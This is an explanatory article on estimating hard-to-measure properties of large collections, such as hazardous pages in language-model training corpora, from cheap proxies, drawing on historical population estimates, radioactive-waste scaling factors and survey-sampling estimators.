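# Estimating hard-to-measure properties of large datasets from easily measured proxies

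## What is estimated, and what counts as a proxy

Proxy estimation is a way to estimate how much of something a large collection contains without measuring it in every item. An investigator measures a proxy that is easy to observe across the whole collection, measures the property of interest in a small part of it, and uses the relation between the two to estimate the total. Scholars estimated populations this way from the 1660s on, before the first British census of 1801, and engineers now use it to estimate the contents of radioactive waste drums. The same problem arises with training corpora, the collections of text from which language models learn.

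Much of the text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, collected over two weeks. Suppose someone wants to know how many of those pages would give real help to a person building a chemical weapon. A chemist could judge any one page, but judging them all at a minute per page would take about four thousand years of nonstop work.

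The *target property* is what we want to know about each item but is hard to measure, in this case whether a page is hazardous. The *reference label* is the result of that hard measurement, here the chemist's verdict. A *proxy* is a measurement that is related to the target property and easy to make for every item, such as whether a page contains the name of a nerve agent. The *labelled sample* is the set of items that have both a proxy value and a reference label.

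The target property must be defined before it can be measured, and the definition affects the estimate. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist text in Dolma, an open training corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used one model, Gemma 4, to search the same 200,000 documents under three definitions of extremism. It identified 301 documents under a definition based on hostility between an in-group and an out-group, 205 under a scholar's list of extremist traits, and 195 under the British government's wording. More data would not make these counts agree, because each one measures a different property.

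### A worked example with 1,000 documents

Suppose a set of 1,000 documents is small enough that the chemist has read them all, and 20 are hazardous. A keyword list flags 50 documents, of which 15 are hazardous and 35 are harmless. It misses the other 5 hazardous documents and correctly leaves 945 harmless ones unflagged. The basic terms are all defined from these counts.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the set |
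|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all documents that have the target property | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Flagged share | Share of all documents that the proxy flags | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged documents that have the target property | 15/50 = 30% |
| Recall | Share of documents with the target property that the proxy flags | 15/20 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of documents without the target property that the proxy flags | 35/980 = 3.6% |
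| Miss rate | Share of unflagged documents that have the target property | 5/950 = 0.5% |
| Proxy ratio | Documents with the target property per flagged document | 20/50 = 0.4 |

Recall and the miss rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the five hazardous documents that the list missed. Those five are a quarter of the hazardous documents but only one in 190 of the unflagged documents. When the target property is rare, recall can be poor even if the miss rate is tiny.

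The flagged share here is two and a half times the prevalence. The two would be equal only if the list flagged as many harmless documents as it missed hazardous ones, which is unlikely when hazardous content is rare. Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1 in this set, so wrongly flagging just 3.6% of them produces 35 false alarms, more than the total number of hazardous documents.

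Multiplying the number of flagged documents by the precision removes the false alarms but leaves out the misses, so it gives 50 × 0.3 = 15 when the true number is 20. The proxy ratio corrects for both errors because it equals precision divided by recall (0.30/0.75 = 0.4). Radioactive-waste specialists call this ratio the scaling factor. If the same keyword list flagged 500,000 documents in a corpus of ten million and the ratio were still 0.4, the estimate would be 200,000 hazardous documents.

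The estimate then depends on whether the ratio of 0.4 also holds in the corpus. Low precision, such as being wrong about 70% of the items flagged, does much less harm in estimation than in filtering, provided the ratio is about the same in the labelled sample as in the corpus. A proxy can be a yes-or-no flag, a count of suspicious terms, or a score between 0 and 1. For a count or score, the ratio is the amount of the target property per unit.

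### Proxies for text and their cost

The proxy for text that takes the least computing power is a keyword list. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for dangerous biological knowledge that first checks each document against a list of blocked terms. This check needs no machine-learning model and, by EleutherAI's account, takes trivial computing power. About 90% of documents pass, and the rest, which contain two or more blocked terms, go on to a small classifier. The share sent to the classifier is not an estimate of how much of the web is hazardous.

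A list of web domains can be an even easier proxy to measure, because it does not require the text. Hugging Face, a hosting service for models and datasets, has an index of Common Crawl with one row for each crawled page, giving its host name and language. Anyone can count the pages from a list of suspect sites with an ordinary database query. However, this count cannot distinguish one dangerous thread on a forum from the forum's other pages, because they all share a host name.

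A full-text index works like the index of a book. Building it takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each count of a word or phrase takes one query instead of a pass through the whole corpus. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the Apertus models, a Swiss family of open language models. One of their search lists has 17 chemical terms from a manual on chemical warfare agents. It includes phosgene and sulfur mustard, but also glycerine and nitric acid, which are common in harmless text. They report raw counts rather than shares, arguing that what a model memorises depends on how often something appears in its training data. That choice is defensible, but the number of mentions is only a rough proxy for the number of hazardous documents.

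Small trained classifiers take account of more than single words. Developers commonly have a large model label a sample and then train a small model to imitate those labels. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web dataset sorted by subject and quality, a model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million documents so that a model with half a billion could label the rest. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and running costs rise with them.)

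The saving is large. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which concerns medical web text in French, gives the computing time for each step on the same type of processor:

| Model | Documents | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 18.9 million | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 1 million | 78.0 | 78 |
| 235-billion-parameter model | 500,000 | 104.5 | 209 |

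At these rates, and if other pages are about as long, the small classifier would take roughly 670 GPU-hours to process Common Crawl's August pages, and the largest model would take around 450,000.

The most expensive proxy is a large model used as a judge, which reads a written definition and the document and returns a verdict. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made 143,933 classifications of short text lines for about $104 in a study of English grammar. At that price per item, classifying 2.14 billion items would cost about $1.5 million, and web pages would cost more because they are longer than those lines. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole training corpus, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller fine-tuned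 model.

Whether a property is practical to measure across a whole corpus depends on the computing resources available. *propella-1* (2026) reports a run in which a model with 4 billion parameters annotated about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours, on 3,936 processors. A measurement that one group can make only on a sample may therefore be one that another group can make on the whole corpus and use as a proxy.

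### Errors in the reference label

Keyword lists, domain lists and index counts cannot serve as the reference label because they don't capture a document's meaning. A small classifier is also a poor choice because at best it reproduces the labels it was trained on. The remaining options are human experts and large models used as judges. Experts are slow and sometimes disagree, so in practice a large model often supplies the labels that later users treat as true.

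Chen and colleagues wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tested their classifiers on documents that a model had written for the purpose. A prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), and a small fine-tuned classifier had 0.94. On the real corpus, the small classifier did better. When they added the prompted judge as a second step after it, the filtering no longer reduced the trained model's score on hazardous questions, and the score even rose slightly. They suspect that the synthetic test documents differed too much from real ones.

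Nikolaev and Mattheis checked more directly by asking four models whether each of their 200,000 documents met any of the three definitions. Each model flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every flagged document and confirmed between 217 and 280 per model, which removed most of the disagreement. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are correct. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 texts that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had approved. She classed 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news reports about extremists or terrorists.

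All 30 texts count as hits if the models' verdict is the reference label, but only a third do if the expert's is, or a little over half if hate speech also counts. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the models had discarded. Missed documents make the count too low, but wrongly approved ones make it too high, and the expert found many of those. The model-approved count could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what the expert would call extremist.

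When the target property is rare, even a small error rate can lead to a large overestimate. If a judge labels all 1,000 documents and correctly flags the 20 hazardous ones, but also flags 1% of the 980 harmless ones, it will flag about 30 in total, which is about 50% too many.

### Sampling error and bias

Even with perfect labels, a sample differs from the whole by chance. A random draw of 100 documents from the set of 1,000 contains two hazardous ones on average, but about one in eight such draws contains none. This is *sampling error*, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

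Statisticians usually state the size of the sampling error as a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Suppose the 1,000 documents were themselves a random sample from a far larger corpus. If 20 of them are hazardous, the interval for the hazardous share of the corpus is about 1.3% to 3.1%. With 2,000 hazardous documents in a sample of 100,000, the interval narrows to 1.9% to 2.1%. If Mattheis's 30 texts are treated as a simple random sample, the 10 extremist texts among them give an interval of about 19% to 51%.

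*Bias* is error in the same direction in every sample. Suppose an analyst skips the chemist and counts every flagged document as hazardous. The sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of 5%, with an interval of 3.8% to 6.5%. In a sample of 100,000 with the same flagged share, the interval is 4.9% to 5.1%. The true share, 2%, lies outside both intervals, so the analyst has only become more confident in a wrong estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes such intervals as "narrow but centered on the wrong quantity". The paper covers a family of methods that average a model's predictions over a whole dataset and then correct the average with a small labelled sample.

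Estimates are biased if the reference labels are faulty, if the labelled sample comes from an unusual part of the corpus, or if the proxy ratio comes from a different kind of corpus. Collecting more labels of the same sort does not remove the bias. The investigator has to get better labels or draw the sample differently. Noticing the bias is harder than correcting it, because the interval does not reflect it.

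### Counting people from births

Sen (1993) credits John Graunt with the first estimate of this type, in London in 1662. The target property was the number of inhabitants, and the proxies were the christenings and burials that parishes already recorded. In one calculation, Graunt counted the families in some parishes inside the city walls and found about three deaths a year for every eleven families. London as a whole buried about 13,000 people a year, which implied about 48,000 families. He guessed that each household had eight people, which gave a population of 384,000. Men of experience had spoken of millions.

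Others refined the method over the next century. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) recounts that Messance in 1765 and Moheau in 1778 estimated the population of France from births and deaths. In Britain in 1800, Sir Frederick Morton Eden multiplied the number of houses on the tax rolls by the average number of people per house in selected districts. He added an allowance for houses missing from the rolls, in effect a correction for imperfect recall, and arrived at nine million. The first British census confirmed the figure a year later.

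The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace added a calculation of the chance error. His *Sur les naissances, les mariages et les morts*, a memoir in the Paris Academy's volume for 1783, took a ratio of 26 inhabitants per annual birth from earlier local counts. Multiplying this by France's 973,054.5 births a year (the average of two years) gave a population of 25,299,417. Laplace calculated that the local counts would have to cover 771,469 people to make the odds a thousand to one that the estimate was within half a million of the truth, and he recommended counting a million or more to be safe. He also wanted the chosen parishes to have the same ratio of deaths to births as the kingdom, an early attempt to make a sample resemble the whole population.

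Kuusela (2012, *Laplace*) reports that the 1802 count covered places with 2,037,615 inhabitants and 215,599 births over three years, or 28.35 inhabitants per annual birth. Laplace took births in all of France to be one million a year, so he estimated the population at 28,352,845. The old ratio of 26 would have given 26 million.

Laplace calculated odds of about 300,000 to 1 against an error of more than half a million people. Those odds cover only sampling error. The round figure of one million births was also approximate, and a 1% error in it would change the population estimate by more than 280,000. He also chose the communes deliberately, to cover every climate and to find "zealous and intelligent mayors" (quoted in USGS's *Introduction to the handbook*, 2005). If birth rates in well-run communes differed from those elsewhere, counting more such communes would not have revealed the difference.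 The government's enumeration, ordered for 1801, was about a million lower, but it was reputed to be unreliable, so we can't use it to determine which figure was more accurate.

Survey statisticians now call a proxy of this kind an auxiliary variable. Gonçalves, Moura and Migon, in *Auxiliary information*, define it by its correlation with the quantity of interest. The ratio calculation has hardly changed since Laplace. The main practical difference Kuusela finds between Laplace's survey and a modern one is that a statistician today would choose the places at random.

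## How scaling factors work in radioactive waste, and what they require of a proxy

Nuclear power plants seal used filters, contaminated clothing and the resins that clean their cooling water into drums and other packages. Repositories limit how much they accept of certain radionuclides (radioactive forms of elements), so someone has to work out how much of each a package contains. Cobalt-60 and caesium-137 can be measured with a detector outside the drum, because the gamma rays they give off pass through its wall. The detector can't pick up nickel-63, which emits beta particles, or plutonium-238, which emits mainly alpha particles, because the waste and the drum stop those particles.

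Many of the radionuclides that the detector does not pick up are long-lived. Nickel-63 has a half-life of 100 years, compared with 5.3 years for cobalt-60. After a century, half of the nickel-63 remains but only about one part in 500,000 of the cobalt-60.

To measure nickel-63 directly, a laboratory has to take a sample out of the drum and separate the nickel from everything else. *Determination of scaling factors to estimate the radionuclide inventory of wastes* (Taddei, Macacini and colleagues, 2014) describes this kind of analysis on 21 drums from a research reactor in São Paulo. The researchers dissolved resin from the drums in hot acids, one or two grams at a time, then passed the solution through columns that each captured particular elements. The work is slow and expensive, and taking the samples exposes people to radiation.

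Engineers therefore analyse a limited number of samples and calculate the scaling factor from them, here the ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60. For every other package they measure only the cobalt:

activity of nickel-63 = scaling factor × activity of cobalt-60

Nickel-63 is the target property here, cobalt-60 is the proxy, and the laboratory analysis supplies the reference label. Engineers call the proxy the *key nuclide* and the target a *difficult-to-measure nuclide*. ISO's *Nuclear energy — Nuclear fuel technology — Scaling factor method* (2007) is the international standard for the method. *Determination and Use of Scaling Factors for Waste Characterization* (2009), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the method and surveys practice in twenty countries. At the time of the survey, France used a scaling factor of 1.4 for nickel-63 in resins, so a package of resin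 with 10 billion becquerels of cobalt-60 (a becquerel is one decay per second) would count as holding 14 billion becquerels of nickel-63.

The method grew out of American practice in the 1970s. Disposal sites then accepted waste only if its concentration of transuranic elements (those heavier than uranium, such as plutonium) was below a set limit. Plant operators estimated that concentration from cerium-144, which often showed up in their gamma measurements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the approach in 1983.

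### The four steps

The IAEA, following ISO, divides the procedure into four steps. Engineers first study what could change the ratio, such as the reactor's type, metals, water chemistry and any history of damaged fuel. They use this to plan which plants and waste streams to sample. A waste stream is waste of one kind from one part of a plant, such as spent resin from the system that purifies the reactor water.

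The second step is sampling and laboratory analysis. If the waste is a liquid or flows like one, workers can stir it first, and ISO considers a small number of samples enough. Mixed solid waste needs many more. British plants take 50 to 250 swabs from surfaces for each waste stream, combine the swabs from each area and analyse part of the mixture. ISO also wants samples that cover a wide range of concentrations, because a relation between two quantities is hard to detect when neither varies much.

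Radioactive decay and detection limits both affect the scaling factor. Cobalt-60 decays much faster than nickel-63, so the ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60 in a sealed drum nearly doubles in five years. Laboratories correct for this by calculating every result back to a common date, usually the day the plant produced the waste. Some samples contain too little of a nuclide for the laboratory to detect. France leaves these results out, while many programmes enter the detection limit as if it were the measured value. Both ways of handling them tend to raise the factor.

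In the third step, engineers decide whether the method applies, which ISO calls the crucial decision. They plot the target against the key nuclide and look for a correlation. If they find none, they separate the data by waste stream and look again.

The last step is to calculate the factor and apply it to each package, which requires a value for the key nuclide. Plants can use a gamma spectrometer, which identifies cobalt-60 by the energy of its gamma rays. A simple dose-rate meter is cheaper, but it responds to every gamma emitter in the drum, so plants have to estimate the proxy value by calculating how much of the dose comes from cobalt-60.

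### Why a ratio can hold

The IAEA gives two reasons to expect a steady ratio between two radionuclides. The radionuclides may form in similar ways, and they may travel through the plant in similar ways.

Nickel-63 and cobalt-60 do both. The steels and alloys in a reactor contain nickel and cobalt. Small amounts corrode, the water carries them through the core, and neutrons turn some of the ordinary nickel into nickel-63 and some of the ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60. Both metals meet the same neutrons, so the number of neutrons cancels out of the ratio:

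activity of nickel-63 / activity of cobalt-60 = (M₁ × c₁ × λ₁) / (M₂ × c₂ × λ₂)

M is the amount of the ordinary element in the core, c is its tendency to capture neutrons, and λ is the decay rate of the product; 1 denotes nickel and 2 denotes cobalt. The formula leaves out everything that happens after the capture, but the IAEA reports that it agrees reasonably well with measured values for this pair. Nickel and cobalt are both mostly insoluble, so the water tends to carry them to the same places.

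Plutonium-238 builds up in the uranium fuel when atoms capture several neutrons in turn, whereas cobalt-60 comes from the reactor's metal parts. But the same neutrons drive both processes, and both elements are insoluble and stick to surfaces, so their ratio stays about the same while the reactor runs steadily. If the cladding around a fuel rod cracks, plutonium leaks into the water and the amount of cobalt does not change, so a scaling factor measured before the crack underestimates the plutonium.

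Operators deal with this in different ways. Japanese engineers sorted their plants into groups by how much fuel had failed. The French operator EDF declares alpha emitters only after a serious fuel failure. It then measures the ratio of total alpha activity to cobalt-60 in that reactor's cooling water and uses that instead of a fixed factor.

A radionuclide can be a poor proxy for another with the same origin if the two are transported differently. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 both come from the splitting of uranium, at similar rates, and both have half-lives of about 30 years. But caesium dissolves easily in water, while strontium does so only under some conditions. In Canadian reactors, the ratio of strontium-90 to caesium-137 varies more than twentyfold, from 0.017 in resins from the main cooling circuit to 0.14 in compacted waste and 0.37 in incinerator ash. Spanish engineers found that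 cobalt-60 predicts strontium-90 better than caesium-137 does because its transport is more similar, even though it has a different origin.

Despite this physics, the method remains empirical. ISO requires a key nuclide to correlate with the target, have a half-life of years rather than days, and be active enough to measure. It recommends, but does not require, that the two nuclides be produced in similar ways or have similar physical properties. Several countries estimate carbon-14 from cobalt-60, although the two have little in common. A correlation without a known cause can give good estimates, but engineers using it don't know what would make it fail, whereas with plutonium they know to watch for damaged fuel.

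Sometimes the proxy and the hard-to-measure nuclide are not correlated. The United States and several other countries have had trouble finding usable factors for tritium (radioactive hydrogen) and carbon-14 in some waste streams. Taddei and colleagues found no factor linking tritium to either cobalt-60 or caesium-137. They attribute this to tritium's chemical form, since most of it is part of water molecules and does not settle where metal particles do. They did find factors for carbon-14, and France and Canada also use such factors, so the problem with carbon-14 is limited to particular places.

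Where no scaling factor works, countries use an average concentration, a theoretical value or an upper bound. Spain found that the concentration of technetium-99 in one kind of waste did not change with the key nuclide. In such cases, engineers often assign the same average concentration to all the waste, so the gamma measurement does not affect the estimate. Canada measured how much tritium and carbon-14 left the chimney of a waste incinerator, which let it estimate tritium indirectly. It estimates carbon-14 from cobalt-60 and then tritium from carbon-14, so errors in the first ratio also affect the tritium estimate.

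### Grouping by waste stream

Engineers have to decide how widely a factor applies. Reactor type often matters because the metals differ. Pressurised water reactors contain more nickel relative to cobalt than boiling water reactors do, and their waste has a higher ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60.

Waste streams within one type of reactor do not always need separate factors. Japanese engineers sorted dry waste from boiling water reactors by three parts of the plant and three kinds of contamination, which could have required nine factors for nickel-63. They found no appreciable difference among these categories, so they used one factor for each group of plants built from similar metals. ISO also suggests that corrosion products such as nickel-63 might not need a separate factor for each stream. But the French factor for nickel-63 was 1.4 in resins and 0.23 in water filters, a sixfold difference.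 The ratio can therefore vary a good deal between kinds of waste, even for the pair with the best physical reason to have a steady ratio.

Processing can also change a ratio. In Japanese incinerators, carbon-14 burns to carbon dioxide and leaves through the chimney, while cobalt-60 stays in the ash. A factor from unburnt waste would therefore greatly overstate the carbon-14 in the ash. The ratio of nickel-63 to cobalt-60 hardly changes, because neither metal evaporates at those temperatures. The Canadian incinerator restricts the air supply in its first stage, so some carbon-14 stays in the ash, and the ratio of carbon-14 to cobalt-60 is close to that in other bulk waste.

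Smaller groups fit the waste better but leave fewer samples in each, so German engineers keep their groups as large as they can and separate mainly by reactor type. Some American plants pool the data from two waste streams if a statistical test finds no difference between them, but with few samples the test can easily miss a real difference. France used the same factors for all 58 of its reactors, and about a third of those factors came from fewer than ten measurements.

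### Logarithmic scales and the choice of average

Concentrations in nuclear waste often vary by several powers of ten. On ordinary axes, a few very active samples stretch the scale and the rest crowd into one corner. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, the points spread out and a correlation becomes visible. A constant ratio appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the ratio falls as the key nuclide increases. Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small, since a point three times too high sits only about half a step above the line.

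The concentrations and their ratios are both roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. The average of log-normal ratios depends heavily on the kind of average used. For example, ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 3.7 but a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 1. ISO uses the geometric mean for constant factors, as did about half of the countries in the IAEA survey. The geometric mean describes a typical package well because about half the ratios lie above it and half below.

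A repository also needs the total amount of the target across all packages, which the geometric mean can underestimate. If three packages each hold one unit of cobalt-60 and have these three ratios, together they contain 11.1 units of the target. The geometric mean predicts 3 units, and the arithmetic mean predicts 11.1.

We can calculate the gap for any log-normal ratio R. Let x be the natural logarithm of R, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The geometric mean is then e^μ. To get the arithmetic mean, we average e^x over the bell curve:

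mean of R = ∫ e^x × [1/(σ√(2π))] × e^(−(x−μ)²/(2σ²)) dx

The two exponents combine into one, which we can rearrange by completing the square:

x − (x−μ)²/(2σ²) = μ + σ²/2 − (x−μ−σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term describes another bell curve, with its centre at μ + σ², and the area under it is 1. This leaves:

mean of R = e^μ × e^(σ²/2) = geometric mean × exp(σ²/2)

The *geometric standard deviation* is e^σ. If it is 3, about two thirds of the ratios lie between a third of the geometric mean and three times it. Then σ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and exp(σ²/2) ≈ 1.83, so the geometric mean is too low by a factor of 1.83.

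Common acceptance rules allow a gap this large. Taddei and colleagues accept a scaling factor if about 95% of the ratios lie within a factor of ten of the geometric mean. For a scaling factor that barely passes, σ is 1.15 and the arithmetic mean is 1.94 times the geometric mean. Mateev and Stoimenova (2003), in *Generalized Scaling Factor for Estimating the Activity Concentrations of Difficult-to-Measure Nuclides*, call the geometric mean an unbiased estimate of the scaling factor. In their model, its logarithm is an unbiased estimate of the factor's logarithm, but the geometric mean is a biased estimate of the mean ratio.

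All of this assumes that the ratio has nothing to do with how much of the key nuclide a package holds. Real waste can break that assumption. Mateev and Stoimenova list eight measurements of chlorine-36 and caesium-137 from the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary. The two samples with the least caesium have the highest ratios, and the two with the most caesium have the lowest. If we treat the eight samples as equal amounts of waste and use each average to estimate their total chlorine-36, we get:

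| Factor | Chlorine-36 per million units of caesium-137 | Estimated total | Estimate divided by measured total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 10.8 | 59 | 3.6 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 4.6 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Total chlorine-36 divided by total caesium-137 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 1.0 |

Here even the geometric mean is too high. The arithmetic mean is even higher because one sample with very little caesium accounts for more than half the sum of the ratios. The IAEA describes a similar comparison on data with a correlation of 0.7, in which the arithmetic mean overstated the activity by a factor of 8.2 and the geometric mean by a factor of 1.4.

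A more general formula covers both situations. If the target and the key nuclide are each log-normal, dividing the mean of one by the mean of the other gives:

ratio of totals = geometric mean × exp((s₁² − s₂²)/2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the target and the key nuclide. If the ratio is unrelated to the key nuclide, s₁² exceeds s₂² by σ², and the earlier result holds. If the target and the key nuclide vary equally, the geometric mean gives the right total. If the target varies less, as chlorine-36 does at Paks, the geometric mean is too high. No average of the ratios is right in every case. The proxy ratio of 0.4 in the example of 1,000 documents avoids the problem because it is one total divided by another.

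Countries have fixed rules for choosing a method. France fits a straight line through zero when the correlation coefficient R is at least 0.7, and uses the geometric mean when R is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, or with fewer than five data points, it uses the arithmetic mean. These cut-offs come from the IAEA summary of national practices, but the same document's detailed account of France applies them to R², which is stricter because an R² of 0.7 corresponds to an R of about 0.84. The IAEA regards the arithmetic mean as cautious because it tends to be high, so the French rule becomes more cautious as the evidence gets weaker.

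Taddei and colleagues start with the geometric mean instead. If the ratios scatter too widely, they fit a straight line to the logarithms, which allows the ratio to change with the key nuclide:

target = a × (key nuclide)^b

If b is 0.5, a hundred times as much of the key nuclide corresponds to only ten times as much of the target. They accept the fit if the correlation coefficient is at least 0.6. Otherwise they ignore the key nuclide and use the target's average concentration. They also cite recommendations of at least 15 measurements for each factor, and ideally 20 to 40, compared with the French minimum of five.

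### The cost of errors in each direction

If the estimate is too low, a repository may take in more long-lived material than its safety assessment allowed for. Nobody would detect the excess from outside the drums, and the harm could come much later. French safety assessments, for example, consider people digging into the site after 300 years of monitoring.

Estimating too high also causes problems. A repository has a legal limit for each important radionuclide, and if producers declare too much, the declared total can reach that limit while the repository still has room for more drums. Mateev and Stoimenova point out that waste producers have little reason to avoid this. These radionuclides never affect how a reactor's waste is classified in the short term, so a producer can report too much and still ship its drums. The exaggerated totals then distort calculations of what might leak from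 the site in the distant future.

In the early 1990s, for example, the French utility EDF used a scaling factor for iodine-129 of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per unit of caesium-137, taken from the international literature. Samples from its own reactors gave a factor of 10⁻⁶. Packages already in the repository had been recorded as holding 150 times as much iodine-129 as the new factor implied.

In 1983, American regulators asked for concentrations accurate to within a factor of ten. The IAEA notes that the total for a repository is usually more certain than the figure for one package, because high and low errors partly cancel. Errors from a biased scaling factor, such as the early French one for iodine-129, do not cancel.

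### What the two conditions would mean for text

Neither ISO nor the IAEA discusses text. Applying their two conditions to training corpora is an analogy drawn here, not an established method.

Similar production would mean that the proxy and the target property come from the same sources. A nerve agent's name appears in news reports and history articles as well as in instructions for making it, but only the instructions are hazardous. Suppose 25 of the 50 flagged documents in the 1,000-document example were news reports, and a second corpus differs only in having twice as many of those reports. The list would flag 75 documents there, and the old ratio of 0.4 would give an estimate of 30 hazardous documents when there are still 20. A proxy that comes from writing instructions, such as the agent's name near quantities and temperatures, should depend less on how much news a corpus contains.

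Similar transport would mean that hazardous and flagged documents survive processing at similar rates. Developers usually remove duplicates and low-quality pages before they train a model. Suppose a quality filter deletes many forum posts, including 10 of the 20 hazardous documents but only 10 of the 50 flagged ones. The true ratio falls from 0.4 to 10/40, or 0.25, so using the old ratio gives an estimate of 16 hazardous documents instead of 10. The same error arises in a Japanese incinerator when carbon-14, the target, escapes while the proxy stays behind. An investigator can avoid it by drawing the labelled sample from the corpus after processing, just as an engineer can sample the ash.

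In a corpus, web pages, computer code and scientific papers would correspond to different waste streams. Each might need its own ratio, and splitting the labels among them would leave fewer for estimating each ratio.

The analogy between keyword ratios and scaling factors is weakest for nickel-63 and cobalt-60, because engineers can calculate their ratio from the metals in the reactor before taking any samples. No similar formula predicts the number of hazardous pages per thousand mentions of sarin. A keyword ratio is more like the factor for carbon-14, which engineers use only in the waste streams where samples support it.

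## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents and a keyword list flags 1 million of them. A chemist labels a random 1,000 of the flagged documents and finds that 300 are hazardous. She also labels a random 10,000 of the 99 million unflagged documents and finds 2. The precision is therefore 30% and the miss rate is 0.02%. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives the number of hazardous documents:

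1,000,000 × 0.30 + 99,000,000 × 0.0002 = 300,000 + 19,800 = 319,800

That is 0.32% of the corpus. The proxy ratio is about 0.32, and recall is 300,000/319,800, or about 94%.

This calculation weights each labelled document by the number of documents it represents in the corpus, which is 1,000 for a flagged document and 9,900 for an unflagged one. If an analyst gave all 302 hazardous documents a weight of 1,000, the estimate would be 302,000, because the two unflagged ones would count for 2,000 documents instead of 19,800.

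The chemist sampled the two groups separately, so her weighted sample has exactly the right share of flagged documents, and every estimator in this section gives 319,800. The estimators differ if she instead draws one random sample from the whole corpus. Suppose she labels 10,000 documents this way and the true total is 319,800. She should expect about 100 flagged documents, but by chance she gets 110, of which 33 are hazardous. Among the other 9,890 documents, she finds 2 that are hazardous.

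Scaling up from the labels alone gives 35/10,000 × 100 million = 350,000. This is too high mainly because the sample contains 10% too many flagged documents. The analyst can detect the excess because the keyword list flagged exactly 1% of the whole corpus. The estimators below use this known rate in different ways.

### The ratio estimator

Let x be a document's proxy value, here 1 if the list flags it and 0 if not. Let y be its reference label, 1 if it is hazardous and 0 if not. The ratio estimator is:

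target total = (sum of y / sum of x in the labelled sample) × proxy total in the corpus

In the example this gives 35/110 × 1,000,000, or about 318,000. Laplace's calculation had the same form, with inhabitants as y and births as x. The method needs only the proxy's total for the corpus, not its value for each document. It works best when the target rises in proportion to the proxy.

The ratio estimator is slightly biased because its denominator varies by chance. Dividing by a number that is 10% too low makes the result 11% too high, but dividing by one that is 10% too high makes it only 9% too low, so the errors don't quite cancel. The numerator makes up for part of this, because samples with more flagged documents usually have more hazardous ones too. For n labelled documents, the bias as a share of the true total is roughly:

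(1/n) × [Var(x)/mean(x)² − Cov(x, y)/(mean(x) × mean(y))]

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity's values are, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In this corpus the bracket is 99 − 92.8 = 6.2. With 10,000 labels the bias is 0.06%, or about 200 documents. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error over repeated samples, is about 48,000 documents. Doubling the sample halves the bias but reduces the standard error by only about 30%, so the bias matters less as the sample grows.

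The ratio estimator can be undefined in small samples. More than a third of random samples of 100 documents from this corpus would contain no flagged documents, which would make the estimator's denominator zero.

### The difference and regression estimators

The difference estimator, which Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, begins with a prediction for every document in the corpus. It then adds a correction for the average error of those predictions on the labelled sample. With N documents in the corpus, it is:

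target total = sum of predictions in the corpus + (N/n) × sum of (y − prediction) in the labelled sample

The simplest prediction is the flag itself, which means predicting that every flagged document is hazardous. The estimate is then 1,000,000 + 10,000 × (35 − 110) = 250,000.

*Model Assisted Data Integration* (2026) gives a short proof that this estimator is unbiased. Over repeated random samples, the correction averages to the true total minus the total of the predictions, so adding the total of the predictions gives the true total on average. The proof works for any predictions that the analyst fixed before drawing the sample, even the same number for every document. Poor predictions increase the estimate's chance error but do not bias it.

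In this corpus they increase it a lot. The standard error is about 85,000 documents, compared with 56,000 for the labels alone, so the analyst would do better to ignore the keyword list than to use it this way. The sample has ten flagged documents too many. At a precision of 30%, about three of those ten are hazardous, but the difference estimator subtracts all ten.

The regression estimator subtracts three. It multiplies the adjustment by b, the slope of a straight line fitted to y and x in the labelled sample:

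target total = (N/n) × sum of y + b × [proxy total − (N/n) × sum of x in the labelled sample]

For a yes-or-no proxy, the slope is the precision minus the miss rate. Here the slope is 0.2998, so the estimate is 350,000 + 0.2998 × (1,000,000 − 1,100,000), or about 320,000.

The fitted line does not have to pass through zero, which is the main advantage over the ratio estimator. With this keyword list the advantage is tiny, because the miss rate is so low that the line almost passes through zero. The advantage would be larger if the proxy were a count of suspicious terms and many hazardous documents contained none of them.

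The drawback of estimating b from the labelled sample is that the variance then has no exact formula, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes. Statisticians usually apply the difference estimator's variance formula to the errors that remain after fitting, which works well in large samples.

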